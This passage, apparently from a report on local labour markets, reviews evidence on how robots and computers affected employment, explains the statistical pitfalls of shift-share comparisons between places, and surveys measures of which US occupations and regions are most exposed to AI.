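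Robots displaced factory work even though total employment stayed flat. Manufacturing job losses were about half as large as in the United States, and new service jobs, especially in services that local businesses buy, made up for all of them.

Dauth and colleagues used social security records that follow each worker from job to job to see who adjusted. People already working in exposed factories became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new role that paid better and involved less routine work. Factories shrank mainly by hiring fewer young people, who started their careers in services instead. Young people in exposed areas also became more likely to go to university and less likely to take vocational training. Some may have ended up better off, and the researchers don't claim to know whether young people lost out overall.

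Average earnings barely changed because gains for workers who stayed at their plant roughly offset significant losses for those who had to leave it. Two machine operators with similar histories could end up with very different earnings.

The researchers don't establish why Germany differed. They found displacement was concentrated in areas with weaker unions, so labor institutions may matter. A strong union might push an employer to retrain its staff and hire fewer people rather than lay workers off.

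### Computers changed the mix of jobs

Computers spread through offices as well as factories, which makes them a useful comparison for AI. In *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared the effects of computers with those of Chinese imports in the same 722 commuting zones.

They assumed that computers replace routine work, meaning tasks that follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly. Using government descriptions of what each occupation involves, they scored how routine it was:

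routine intensity = ln(routine tasks) − ln(manual tasks) − ln(abstract tasks)

Manual tasks, such as repair or cleaning, need physical adaptability, and abstract tasks involve solving problems or managing people. The highest-scoring occupations in 1980, which made up a third of employment, counted as routine. A zone's exposure to computers was the share of its workers in those occupations, and the instrument for exposure was the share that its 1950 industries would predict.

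This exposure was almost uncorrelated with exposure to Chinese imports, so Autor and colleagues could estimate the two effects separately. Imports hit towns that made furniture, toys or clothes. Routine work was common in other factory areas and also in New York, Chicago, Dallas and Los Angeles, which had many clerical workers. The table shows the change over ten years in the share of working-age people with each kind of job.

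| Kind of job | One point more routine work in the zone | $1,000 more Chinese imports per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Managerial, professional and technical | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Production, clerical and sales | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| Craft, repair, farm and service | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.22 |
| All jobs | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.83 |

Imports reduced employment across occupations, while computers significantly reduced only routine jobs. The paper concludes that growth in other occupations largely offset the routine losses, so exposure to computers did not reduce overall employment.

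That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure to computers differed by about 3.7 points of routine work, which at −0.21 per point implies a fall of about 0.8 points in the employment ratio per decade. The same comparison for imports gives 0.9 points. The estimate for computers is very imprecise and depends on the method. The fall shrinks to 0.2 points when the researchers leave out imports, and it becomes a small gain when they measure routine work separately for manufacturing and other industries. They found no statistically significant fall, but they couldn't rule out a sizable one.

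Women lost jobs overall. Men's losses in routine work were offset by men's gains in managerial and professional jobs, but women made no such gains. Women's employment ratio fell by 1.8 percentage points more per decade in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Among people under 40 and people with at least a year of college, any replacement jobs were professional or managerial. Among older and less-educated workers, they were manual and often poorly paid.

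The effect also shifted from manufacturing to other industries. In a draft of the same paper (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2012), one point more routine work in a zone's factories lowered the share of working-age people in routine factory jobs by 0.13 points in the 1980s, 0.10 in the 1990s and 0.02 after 2000. Outside manufacturing, the corresponding loss of routine jobs grew from 0.08 points in the 1980s to 0.18 in the 1990s and 0.28 after 2000. Factory data alone would have suggested that the disruption from computers was over in the 2000s, when it was speeding up in offices.

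### Looking beyond total employment

Local data on total employment would have revealed the damage robots did in the United States. The same data would have shown little in Germany, where robots changed which jobs young people entered, or in American zones exposed to computers, where women's employment and the mix of occupations changed.

There is good reason to expect a new technology to change hiring and occupations before total employment. An employer can stop recruiting for a role as soon as a machine can do part of it, while total employment falls only if the people it would have hired don't find other work. The German and computer studies can't confirm this order, because they measure changes over a decade or two and don't show the sequence of events within that time. In both cases, the total may never have fallen. Still, the reasoning suggests that the first places to look for AI's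 effects are hiring of young workers and employment by occupation within each zone, even where the number of jobs is steady.

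## When does a comparison between places reveal a cause?

The studies of Chinese imports and industrial robots both compared harder-hit places with the rest of the country. Most of the research on the conditions under which such a comparison reveals a cause came after the import study. Even when those conditions hold, the comparison can't show how the country as a whole fared.

### What the comparison leaves out

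Suppose a national shock of size 10 hits the furniture industry and nothing else. Zone A has 30% of its jobs in furniture and zone B has 5%. Zone A's shift-share exposure is 0.30 × 10 = 3.0 and zone B's is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

Over the next few years the employment-to-population ratio falls by 1.5 points in zone A and by 0.25 points in zone B. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in exposure gives the slope:

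slope = (−1.5 + 0.25) ÷ (3.0 − 0.5) = −0.5

Each extra unit of exposure goes with a loss of half a point.

Now suppose the same shock also makes furniture cheaper. Households spend the savings on other things, which raises the employment ratio by 0.4 points in every zone.

| | Exposure | Change without the nationwide gain | Change with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone A | 3.0 | −1.50 | −1.10 |
| Zone B | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.15 |
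| Average | 1.75 | −0.875 | −0.475 |
| Slope | | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The slope stays the same because the gain raises both zones equally and cancels out in the subtraction. But if these two equal-sized zones made up the whole country, the national loss would be 0.475 points instead of 0.875. With a nationwide gain of one point, national employment would rise slightly, and the slope would still be −0.5. A researcher who multiplied the slope by the average exposure would report a loss of 0.875 points in all three cases.

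Economists call the part that cancels out the missing intercept. On a graph of employment change against exposure, it moves the whole line up or down without tilting it. Moll, in *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, a set of lecture slides, gives a general version, which for employment looks like this:

change in zone i = α + β × (exposure of zone i) + γ × (average exposure of all zones) + other local causes

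Here α is the change that would have happened everywhere without the shock. A comparison between zones estimates β, but the national effect of one more unit of average exposure is β + γ. Average exposure is the same for all zones at a given time, so comparing zones can't reveal γ. In the example, γ is about 0.23 and the national effect is about −0.27 per unit, roughly half the slope. If lost paychecks in furniture towns had instead reduced orders for businesses across the country, γ would be negative and the national loss would be larger than the slope implies.

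Moll's example is the claim that Chinese imports explain a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing jobs, which is valid only under strong assumptions about γ.

The missing intercept matters less to someone looking for concentrated losses, because the comparison still shows which zone fell behind and by how much. The comparison alone can't show whether that zone lost jobs at all, since with a large enough nationwide gain zone A would have grown, only more slowly than zone B.

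### If the industry shares are as good as random

The slope measures the effect of the shock only if nothing else made zone A do worse. Furniture towns might also have fewer graduates or older factories. Researchers can argue that such differences don't matter based on either the shares (how much of each industry a zone started with) or the shocks (what happened to each industry nationally).

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift developed the argument from shares. It requires that, without the shock, zones with many furniture jobs would have changed in the same way as zones with few. This is the assumption behind difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group. When a study uses many industries, the assumption must hold for each industry's share. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) explains that, under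 this argument, neither the nature nor the number of the shocks helps to establish a cause.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and co-authors also showed that a shift-share estimate is a weighted average of the estimates from using each industry's share on its own. The weights, called Rotemberg weights, add up to one, though some can be negative. They are larger for industries with big shocks and for shares that predict exposure well. Suppose furniture has a weight of 0.7 and an estimate of −0.6, toys have 0.2 and −0.3, and shoes have 0.1 and −0.2. The combined estimate is −0.5, of which furniture contributes −0.42. If furniture towns were declining for some other reason, the toy and shoe estimates would have too little weight to correct the result.

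Researchers can check whether zones with a high share of the most heavily weighted industries were already changing differently before the shock. They can also check whether different industries' shares give similar estimates. If the estimates disagree, either some of the shares are not as good as random or the effect differs from place to place, and this second test can't show which.

Card's study of immigration shows how these checks work. Card compared 124 American cities using the share of residents who came from each of 38 countries. According to *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024), the Mexican share carries half the weight in the estimates for workers with a high school education. A city's Mexican share in 1980 did not predict the wage gap between immigrants and natives in 1980 or 1990, but it did in 2000. This pattern is reassuring. The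 Filipino share, which matters most for college-educated workers, was correlated with the wage gap in all three years, so something other than new immigration may explain the correlation.

The shares route works best when a share exposes a place to only one kind of shock. Borusyak and colleagues call other shares "generic", and industry shares are their main example. A zone full of furniture factories is exposed to Chinese imports, but also to robots, timber prices and housing slumps. Borusyak and colleagues point out that the import study and the robot study use essentially the same shares as instruments for different causes. The shares route would justify the import study only if a zone's furniture jobs affected later employment through imports alone, but those jobs also expose the zone to robots. The robot study has the same problem with imports, so the shares route can't justify either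 study.

### If the industry shocks are as good as random

*Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2018) bases the comparison on random shocks to industries, so the shares of each industry in a place don't have to be random. If a government held a lottery to decide which industries got a subsidy, furniture towns might still differ from other towns in many ways, but troubled towns would on average be no more likely than others to have the winning industries.

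The lottery needs many industries, however. With a single shock, as in the furniture example, the draw might happen to fall on an industry whose towns were already declining, and adding thousands more zones to the data would not help. Researchers can check how many shocks they really have by calculating the effective number:

effective number of shocks = 1 ÷ Σⱼ sⱼ²

where sⱼ is industry j's share of jobs in the average zone. Ten industries of equal size give 10. If one industry has 91% of the jobs and nine others have 1% each, the effective number is only 1.2.

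Borusyak and colleagues proved that a regression across zones gives the same coefficient as a suitably weighted regression across industries that uses the shocks as the instrument. The comparison of zones is therefore no more trustworthy than the comparison of industries.

Researchers can also test the shocks directly by checking whether industries with large shocks already differed from the others. For Chinese imports, Borusyak and colleagues compared industries by wages, skills and investment in computers before the surge, and found no systematic differences. Most of the tests on zones also passed. The case for reading the import estimates as causal therefore depends mainly on the shocks. The robot estimates are harder to defend this way, because Acemoglu and Restrepo had only 19 industries and one of them, car making, accounts for most of the differences in exposure between zones.

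A complication in both studies is that the shares in the import measure add up to less than one, because only some industries compete with Chinese imports. If every manufacturing industry received a random shock averaging 5, a zone with 40% of its jobs in manufacturing would have an expected exposure of 2.0, and a zone with 10% would have 0.5. Much of the difference in exposure would then come from the size of each zone's manufacturing sector, and manufacturing was shrinking for other reasons too.

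The solution is to compare zones with the same total share of manufacturing, measured in the same year as the industry shares, and to let the effect of that total vary by decade. When Borusyak and colleagues adjusted the import study this way, the estimated losses shrank, especially for total employment.

### Why ordinary margins of error are too narrow

A study of 722 commuting zones has fewer than 722 independent pieces of evidence, because zones with the same industries tend to do badly at the same time. If 20 of them specialize in furniture, a rise in timber prices will hurt all 20, even though it has nothing to do with the shock under study. Those 20 zones will also have similar exposure to that shock, because exposure depends on their industries. The usual formulas for the margin of error ignore these links. Researchers often allow for links between zones in the same state, but that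 doesn't solve the problem, because furniture towns in North Carolina and Mississippi are linked too.

Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, measured how serious this problem is using random shocks. They took the real changes in employment and wages in the 722 zones between 2000 and 2007 and each zone's real mix of industries in 1990. Then they gave each of 396 manufacturing industries a random shock and tested whether exposure to these shocks affected local employment, repeating the process 30,000 times. The true effect was always zero, so a correct test at the usual 5% level should have found a significant effect about 5% of the time.

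In 48.5% of tests using one common formula, researchers would have concluded that random numbers changed the American employment rate. With the formula that allows for links within states, the share was 38.1%. For manufacturing employment, the shares were 55.7% and 44.8%.

The corrected method treats zones as related when they share industries, wherever they are. If every zone had only one industry, this would mean grouping zones by industry, with all the furniture zones together and all the toy zones together. Applied to the import study, the method widened the margins of error by 23% to 66%, but the effects remained statistically significant. When there are few industries, or one is much larger than the rest, the method still finds too many false effects, though fewer than the usual formulas do.

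### Earlier trends and repeated shocks

A pre-trend is a gap between the compared groups that was already growing before the supposed cause arrived. Suppose zone A's employment ratio had fallen 0.5 points relative to zone B's over an equally long period before the furniture shock. Then 0.5 points of the 1.25-point gap might be a continuation of that decline, in which case the slope would be −0.3 instead of −0.5.

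The import and robot studies both checked for earlier trends, but zones can pass this test for one outcome and fail it for another. Kovak (2025) notes that in studies of local shocks, population often follows an earlier trend even where other outcomes do not, and cites research on Chinese imports, housing wealth and tariffs as examples. This may partly explain why economists disagree about whether people left the places that Chinese imports hit. Finding no earlier trend also doesn't rule out another cause that arrived at the same time as the shock.

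When shocks come in a series, a comparison can also mix the effect of a new shock with the delayed effects of earlier ones. Suppose the furniture industry is hit equally hard in two successive decades, and each shock lowers zone A's employment by one point in the decade it arrives and another half-point in the next. In the second decade, zone A loses 1.5 points. A researcher who looks only at that decade will attribute the whole loss to the second shock and overstate its immediate effect by half. If zone A instead recovered half a point in the decade after each shock, the researcher would see a loss of only 0.5 points and understate the effect.

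Jaeger, Ruist and Stuhler (2018) argue in *Shift-Share Instruments and the Impact of Immigration* that immigrants tend to settle in the same cities decade after decade, so estimates of how new arrivals affect wages also include the cities' continuing adjustment to earlier arrivals. They propose separating the two by using changes in which countries immigrants come from. This works only if the pattern of shocks changes over time. If the same occupations and places are exposed to AI every year, it will be hard to separate the effect of this year's AI systems from the delayed effects of last year's.

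Repeated shocks can also change the shares. If early imports drive furniture makers out of some zones and not others, later shares partly reflect how those zones responded. Borusyak and colleagues therefore advise measuring the shares just before the first shock in the series. Going back further weakens the instrument, because an old mix of industries is a poorer guide to present exposure, and it doesn't fix the problem of delayed effects.

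### When zones affect each other

The comparison also assumes that what happens in zone A doesn't change employment in zone B. If zone B's factories win customers that zone A's factories have lost, and this erases zone B's loss of 0.25 points, the slope becomes −0.6, which overstates the effect of exposure. If zone B instead sells plywood to zone A's factories and loses an extra 0.25 points, the slope becomes −0.4, which understates it.

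Economists disagree about whether links between zones worsened or reduced the damage from Chinese imports. Adão, Arkolakis and Esposito (2023) found in *General Equilibrium Effects in Space* that employment and wages grew more slowly in zones close to a hard-hit zone, so losses spread. Ugolini and Verma (2025) found in *An Econometric Framework for General Equilibrium Analysis of Trade Shocks* that the links reduced the damage. They estimated that a typical increase in import exposure, about $430 per worker, lowered the manufacturing employment ratio by 0.33 points without accounting for the links and by 0.13 points after accounting for them. Factories that lost their suppliers did worse, but gains at factories elsewhere whose competitors had shrunk outweighed those losses.

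The two studies used different methods. Adão and colleagues looked at all employment from 1990 to 2007, while Ugolini and Verma's main result covers factory jobs from 2000 to 2007. Both depend on models of how goods move around the country, so neither settles the question. Together they show that the bias could go in either direction.

Workers may also move from zone A to zone B and compete for jobs there. Researchers usually measure migration responses by regressing population changes on local shocks, but Borusyak, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2023), in *Understanding Migration Responses to Local Shocks*, argue that this is likely to mislead because workers also consider conditions in the places they might move to. If every town within reach of zone A also makes furniture, zone A's workers may stay because they have nowhere better to go. The regression would wrongly suggest that they are unwilling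 to move.

How much people move seems to depend on the type of shock. Foschi et al. (2025) found that five years after local demand for workers rose, population growth accounted for about 60% of the added employment. People aged 20 to 35 moved most. *Local Shocks and Internal Migration* reports that robots led to a sizable fall in population in exposed zones, while Chinese imports did not. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots had only a small and uncertain effect on population.

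Bassler, Rinz and colleagues (2026), in *A Shock by Any Other Name*, rebuilt several well-known measures of local shocks for the same zones and years, 1994 to 2016, and tracked moves with tax records. Import and export shocks produced almost no migration, but a general rise in local demand for workers cut the number of people leaving by nearly 3% and raised the number arriving by about 5%. Bassler and colleagues advise against applying the lessons of one kind of shock to another, and their caution also applies to AI.

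They also found that trade shocks, measured year by year, had little or no effect on employment, whereas studies that compare whole decades found large losses. One possible reason is that the harm built up slowly. If so, annual comparisons could miss a loss that is obvious ten years later.

### Recovering the national effect

To get from local losses to a national figure, researchers have to bring in something besides the comparison between zones. Acemoglu and Restrepo used an economic model fitted to the local losses from robots. Adão and colleagues instead estimated the effects within and between zones together:

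change in zone i = (direct effect of zone i's own shock) + Σⱼ (effect on zone i of the shock in zone j)

The sum runs over all the other zones. With 722 zones, there are more than 520,000 possible effects of one zone on another and only 722 outcomes from which to estimate them. Adão and colleagues made this manageable by assuming that the effects depend on trade links and a few unknown quantities, such as how readily people stop working when wages fall. They concluded that Chinese imports eliminated about 3 million American jobs between 1990 and 2007. Autor and colleagues' conservative estimate was 1.5 million, but it counted only manufacturing. The estimated national total depends heavily on the model. Earlier models of the whole economy had implied losses roughly a tenth as large as those Adão and colleagues found, partly because they assumed that employment hardly responds to wages.

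Another approach, in *The Missing Intercept* (Wolf, 2023), uses evidence from government spending. Its main example is the 2008 tax rebates. Comparing households shows how much the rebates directly raised spending, but not how that spending affected prices, wages and other people's incomes. Wolf shows that, under certain conditions, an equal rise in government purchases would have the same knock-on effects, which economists have estimated from decades of national data. When the government buys an extra $1 billion of goods, total output rises by about $1 billion, which suggests that the knock-on effects roughly cancel out. The national effect of the rebates on spending was therefore close to the direct effect.

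The two kinds of spending must follow the same path over time, be financed in the same way and occur in similar economic conditions. When these assumptions fail, the method usually overstates the national effect, so Wolf treats the result as an upper limit. The method applies to shocks that change how much people or firms spend, so for robots or AI it could help estimate the effect of lost paychecks on other businesses, but not the effect of replacing workers.

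*Estimating the Missing Intercept* (2025) presents a statistical method for estimating national and local effects together from data on many places over time. The method was designed for shocks such as changes in government spending or stock prices, which have risen and fallen many times. A technology that arrives once and keeps spreading provides much less such variation. Moll guesses that the problem has no general solution and that each application will need its own.

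## Which places and occupations are most exposed to AI?

Researchers estimate which places AI might affect most by looking at the tasks people do at work. They rate each task by how well AI could do it, or by how often people already use AI for it, then average the ratings for each occupation and across the occupations in each place. Studies of Chinese imports began with trade statistics for each industry, and studies of robots began with counts of machines, but nobody keeps a similar record of how much AI each industry uses.

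The result is an exposure score. As with imports and robots, it doesn't measure job losses.

### Rating what AI could do

Most AI exposure scores in use build on ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The ratings cover tasks in O*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations and the 19,265 tasks that people in them do. For each task, raters judged whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs without lowering quality. A task gets a 1 if a language model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 if neither would be enough.

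The average rating of an occupation's tasks is its potential exposure, roughly the share of its tasks that a language model could speed up greatly, whether or not anyone uses one. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, illustrate the calculation with a simplified casino job, the cage operator who exchanges chips for cash. If the job has three equally important tasks, rated 1, 0.5 and 0, its potential exposure is 1.5 ÷ 3, or 0.5. They also list real scores:

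| Occupation | Potential exposure |
|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.95 |
| Data entry keyers | 0.89 |
| Insurance policy processing clerks | 0.83 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 0.80 |
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 0.64 |
| General office clerks | 0.58 |
| Shipping and receiving clerks | 0.50 |
| Stock clerks and order fillers | 0.18 |

Exposure generally rises with the training a job requires. Eloundou and colleagues sorted occupations into five levels of preparation. No one in the lowest level works in an occupation with an exposure score above 0.5. The share is 34.5% in the fourth level and 26.5% in the highest.

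The human raters knew language models well but had little experience of most occupations, and some results look odd, such as a fairly high score for barbers. The researchers also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rate the tasks separately. When judging whether a language model alone would be enough, people and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of tasks. But each answered yes for only about 15% of tasks, so random answers in those proportions would have agreed about 75% of the time. The two sets of ratings match much better when averaged by occupation. Both sets are based on the language models of early 2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

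### Measuring what people already use AI for

Observed exposure is measured from records of the tasks people give to an AI system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts a sample of Claude conversations by the O*NET task they involve. In the first version of this measure, from early 2025, an occupation's score was its share of all Claude use. Hyman and colleagues report a score of 6.16% for computer programmers and 0.36% for mathematicians, even though mathematicians have the maximum potential exposure score of 1. The observed score depends heavily on who uses Claude. If programmers prefer Claude and accountants prefer a rival product, programming will look more exposed than accounting even if both groups use AI equally.

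In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure that combines the two approaches. A task counts as covered only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as possible for a language model and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, and tasks they do with Claude's help get half. A job's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. Suppose Claude does one task alone that takes half the working day, helps with another that takes a fifth, and isn't used for the rest. The job's observed exposure is 0.5 + (0.2 × 0.5), or 60%.

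By this measure, computer programmers are the most exposed occupation, at 75%. Customer service representatives come next, and data entry keyers score 67%. The first version gave data entry 0.02%, but that was its share of all Claude use, while 67% is the share of data entry work that Claude covers, so the two figures can't be compared to find a trend. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, have a score of zero.

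Observed exposure is far below potential exposure. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covers 33%. Legal limits, missing software and the need for human checks may explain part of the gap. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not seen anyone use Claude for it.

The observed figures are probably too low because they leave out other companies' products. In a survey Anthropic (2026) began in April 2026, respondents reported that AI could do a larger share of their work than their occupation's observed score implied. People may overestimate what AI can do in their jobs, so the true figure could lie between the observed and reported ones.

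Some evidence suggests that observed exposure predicts job growth better than potential exposure does. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of each occupation's growth between 2024 and 2034 are 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional ten points of observed exposure, but show no such relationship with potential exposure. The link is slight, though, and shows only that two forecasts agree.

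### From occupations to places

Calculating a place's score takes one more average:

exposure of place i = Σₖ (Lᵢₖ ÷ Lᵢ) × Eₖ

Lᵢₖ is the number of people in occupation k who work in place i, Lᵢ is the total number of workers there, and Eₖ is the occupation's score. The measure has the same form as the robot measure but uses occupations instead of industries.

Suppose one town processes paperwork for insurers and banks and another is a warehouse hub. Each has 10,000 workers in four occupations, with the scores Hyman and colleagues list.

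| Occupation | Score | Workers in the office town | Workers in the warehouse town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 0.802 | 3,000 | 500 |
| General office clerks | 0.576 | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Shipping and receiving clerks | 0.500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Stock clerks | 0.182 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| **Town's exposure** | | **0.60** | **0.34** |

In the office town, the sum of workers times scores is 2,406 + 2,880 + 500 + 182 = 5,968. Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.34 for the warehouse town.

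Real towns also have teachers, nurses, cooks and shop assistants, in fairly similar proportions everywhere. If each town has another 30,000 workers in such jobs, with an average score of 0.30, the office town's exposure falls to 0.37 and the warehouse town's to 0.31. The gap shrinks from 26 points to about 6, even though the bookkeepers' exposure is unchanged.

### What the maps show

Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* applied the 2023 ratings to the jobs in US counties and metropolitan areas. San Jose, California, scored 43% and Las Vegas 31%. San Francisco, New York, Washington and Durham, North Carolina, also scored near the top, while Toledo, Ohio, and Fort Wayne, Indiana, scored low. The average was 35% in metropolitan areas and 30% elsewhere. Within California, county scores ranged from 42.8% in Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, to 26.7% in rural Mono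 County.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes these percentages as the share of workers who could see AI change at least half their tasks. But according to its method note, it multiplied each occupation's average rating by local employment, so the percentages may be closer to average scores like those of the two towns.

*The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, Brookings, 2026) ranks counties and states by Anthropic's measure of observed exposure. The 100 most exposed counties scored between 14% and 19%. They include Manhattan, San Francisco, and the counties around Seattle, Minneapolis and Boulder, Colorado. The 15 most exposed states include Georgia and Arizona, which few people would name as technology centers. The least exposed states scored 10% to 11%, and Nevada ranked last.

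In August 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, scored 386 metropolitan areas using the jobs that employers advertise. Each score is the share of skills in a typical local posting that AI could perform alone or with people checking its work (Sellers, 2026, *The U.S. metros where AI could reshape work the most, ranked*). The scores build on an index from the previous year that rated almost 2,900 skills and put 41% of them in the categories most open to change (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2025). The average score is 44. San Jose has the highest, at 59, followed by Seattle (57), Washington (54), San Francisco (53) and Austin (52). Less obviously, Lexington Park, Maryland, and Huntsville, Alabama, are in the top ten because employers there advertise many defense and engineering jobs. Homosassa Springs, Florida, and Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, have the lowest scores, at about 40.

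Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University's Fletcher School, projects job losses as well as exposure in *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (March 2026). San Jose again ranks highest among large metropolitan areas, and the top 25 includes several university towns, among them Durham, Boulder, Madison, Ann Arbor and Ithaca. Places with little office work, such as Kokomo, Indiana, and Enid, Oklahoma, are among the least affected. According to Fortune (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, the Tufts dean behind the index, expects "wired belts" to follow the Rust Belt, the industrial region that lost many factory jobs.

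*The Iceberg Index* (2025), by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measures exposure as the wage value of the skills that AI systems can technically perform. It counts a skill if tools exist that let a language model do the relevant tasks. MIT Media Lab's *The Labor Market has an Iceberg Problem* (2026) reports that computing and technology jobs, where AI use is easiest to see, account for 2.2% of American wages. The wider set of skills, which includes administrative, financial and professional work, accounts for 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion, and is spread across every state. The difference between these figures is an estimate of what AI could do, so it isn't evidence of hidden job losses. Tennessee has adopted the index to monitor AI's effect on its workers.

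### How the geography differs from trade and robots

The places that score highest for AI exposure are large and well paid and have many graduates, whereas imports and robots mostly threatened factory towns, many of them small. Washington ranks third on Indeed's list of the places most exposed to AI, but it was one of the large commuting zones least exposed to Chinese imports. Toledo and Fort Wayne score low on Brookings' measure, though they are in the industrial Midwest, where earlier automation did much of its damage.

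Some places, however, rank similarly on exposure to Chinese imports and to AI. San Jose was among the most exposed large zones in the import study, when its electronics factories competed with Chinese ones, and it now leads the AI rankings because of its software companies. Orlando was near the bottom for imports and is also one of the least affected large metropolitan areas in Digital Planet's AI projections.

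Of the earlier shocks, office computing is the closest match to AI in the places it exposed. New York, Chicago, Dallas and Los Angeles were exposed to computers because they had many clerical workers, and all four are among the cities where Digital Planet projects the most job losses from AI. Clerical work also explains why some smaller places are more exposed than their size would suggest. State capitals need clerks to process licenses and benefits, and universities need them to handle admissions and payroll. Looking only at the technology industry would miss these places.

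### How much weight the maps can bear

The maps give similar results for San Jose, but the scores behind them differ much more across occupations. Hyman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between potential exposure and the first version of observed exposure, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. One measure therefore accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the other. The correlation rises to 0.63 if observed exposure is instead measured as the share of an occupation's tasks for which people use Claude at all. A place's rank can easily change with the score used, so a finding that holds under only one score deserves some suspicion.

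Exposure can also mean either that AI helps workers or that it replaces them. An accountant who can prepare a tax return in half the time might serve twice as many clients, or the firm might employ half as many accountants. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately didn't distinguish between these outcomes. Anthropic gives half weight to tasks done alongside Claude, assuming that help threatens jobs less than full automation does. Digital Planet assumes nearly the opposite, that occupations where AI helps most will also lose the most jobs, because each employer will need fewer people.

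Estimating job losses from exposure requires many more assumptions. Digital Planet assumes that AI already does 25% of the work in the most automated tasks and that every task is moving along the same S-shaped curve. In its main projection, a task that is 1% automated today becomes 60% automated, and one that is 10% automated reaches 94%. It then applies the relationship between task changes and employment that Autor and Thompson estimated from past decades. The headline projection covers the next two to five years, but the method does not convert steps along the curve into calendar years.

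Digital Planet estimates that 9.3 million of 151 million jobs are at risk, with a range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million, not counting any new jobs that AI creates. Fortune pairs the 9.3 million with $200 billion in lost income, but that is the low end of Digital Planet's income range, and the middle estimate is $757 billion. These projections are useful for deciding where to look for job losses, but they aren't evidence that anyone has lost a job.

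Researchers should measure a place's mix of occupations, like its mix of industries, as it was before the first shock. Indeed's exposure scores use job postings from the 12 months to May 2026. If AI had already led employers in San Jose to advertise fewer programming jobs, the city's score would have fallen just as the damage began. A study of job losses would do better to use the mix of jobs from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

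Places differ little in their exposure to AI, which is the biggest problem for anyone who wants to repeat the import and robot studies. In the import study, some zones had almost no exposure, so researchers could see what happened to places that the shock barely touched. But every place has office work that AI could affect. Suppose AI reduced employment by a tenth of each place's exposure score. Using Brookings' averages, metropolitan areas would lose 3.5% of their jobs and other places 3.0%. A comparison would detect the difference of half a percentage point but miss the three-point loss that all places share, which is called the missing intercept.

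Exposure varies much more between occupations than between places. Potential exposure is 0.80 for bookkeeping clerks and 0.18 for stock clerks, and observed exposure ranges from zero to 75%. Researchers therefore get far more contrast from comparing occupations within a place, or the same occupation in different places, than from comparing the average exposure of places.

### Which workers could cope with losing a job

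Two places with the same exposure could suffer very differently if the jobs disappeared. A software developer with savings in San Francisco has better prospects than a 60-year-old office clerk in a small town. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, combined the 2023 exposure ratings with an index of how well the workers in each occupation could handle a job loss. The index, which Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built for 356 occupations covering 95.9% of the workforce, has four components:

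- savings that workers could draw on quickly;
- how well their skills transfer to other occupations, with more credit for occupations that are likely to grow;
- how densely populated the places they work in are, since changing jobs costs less where there are more employers;
- age, because older workers find it harder to get another job. After the Great Recession, people aged 55 to 64 who had lost a job were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work than those aged 35 to 44.

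About 37.1 million Americans work in the most exposed quarter of occupations. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, such as software developers, lawyers and financial managers. Another 6.1 million are in the quarter of occupations with the lowest capacity to adapt, and about 86% of them are women. The largest groups among these 6.1 million are office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million), and receptionists and information clerks (965,000).

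San Jose and Seattle have the greatest concentrations of people who are exposed to AI but well placed to adapt. The share of workers who are highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt is greatest in smaller cities, especially in the Mountain West and Midwest. College towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Carson City, Nevada, rank high.

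This share averages 3.9% nationally and ranges from 2.4% to 6.9% across metropolitan areas. The highest figure is nearly three times the lowest, a much larger proportional difference than in overall exposure. If half of these jobs disappeared everywhere, employment would fall by about 3.5% in the most affected metropolitan area and 1.2% in the least affected. A researcher would be more likely to detect that difference than the half-point gap in the earlier example.

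The index describes occupations, so it can't distinguish an office clerk who has savings from one who doesn't. Most of the evidence behind it comes from local job losses, after which workers could look for similar jobs that still existed. If AI reduced hiring in several related occupations at once, transferable skills would help workers less than the index implies. A bookkeeper could normally move into billing, for example, but billing clerks have a potential exposure of 0.77, almost as high as a bookkeeper's.

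## What did AI before ChatGPT do to jobs across commuting zones?

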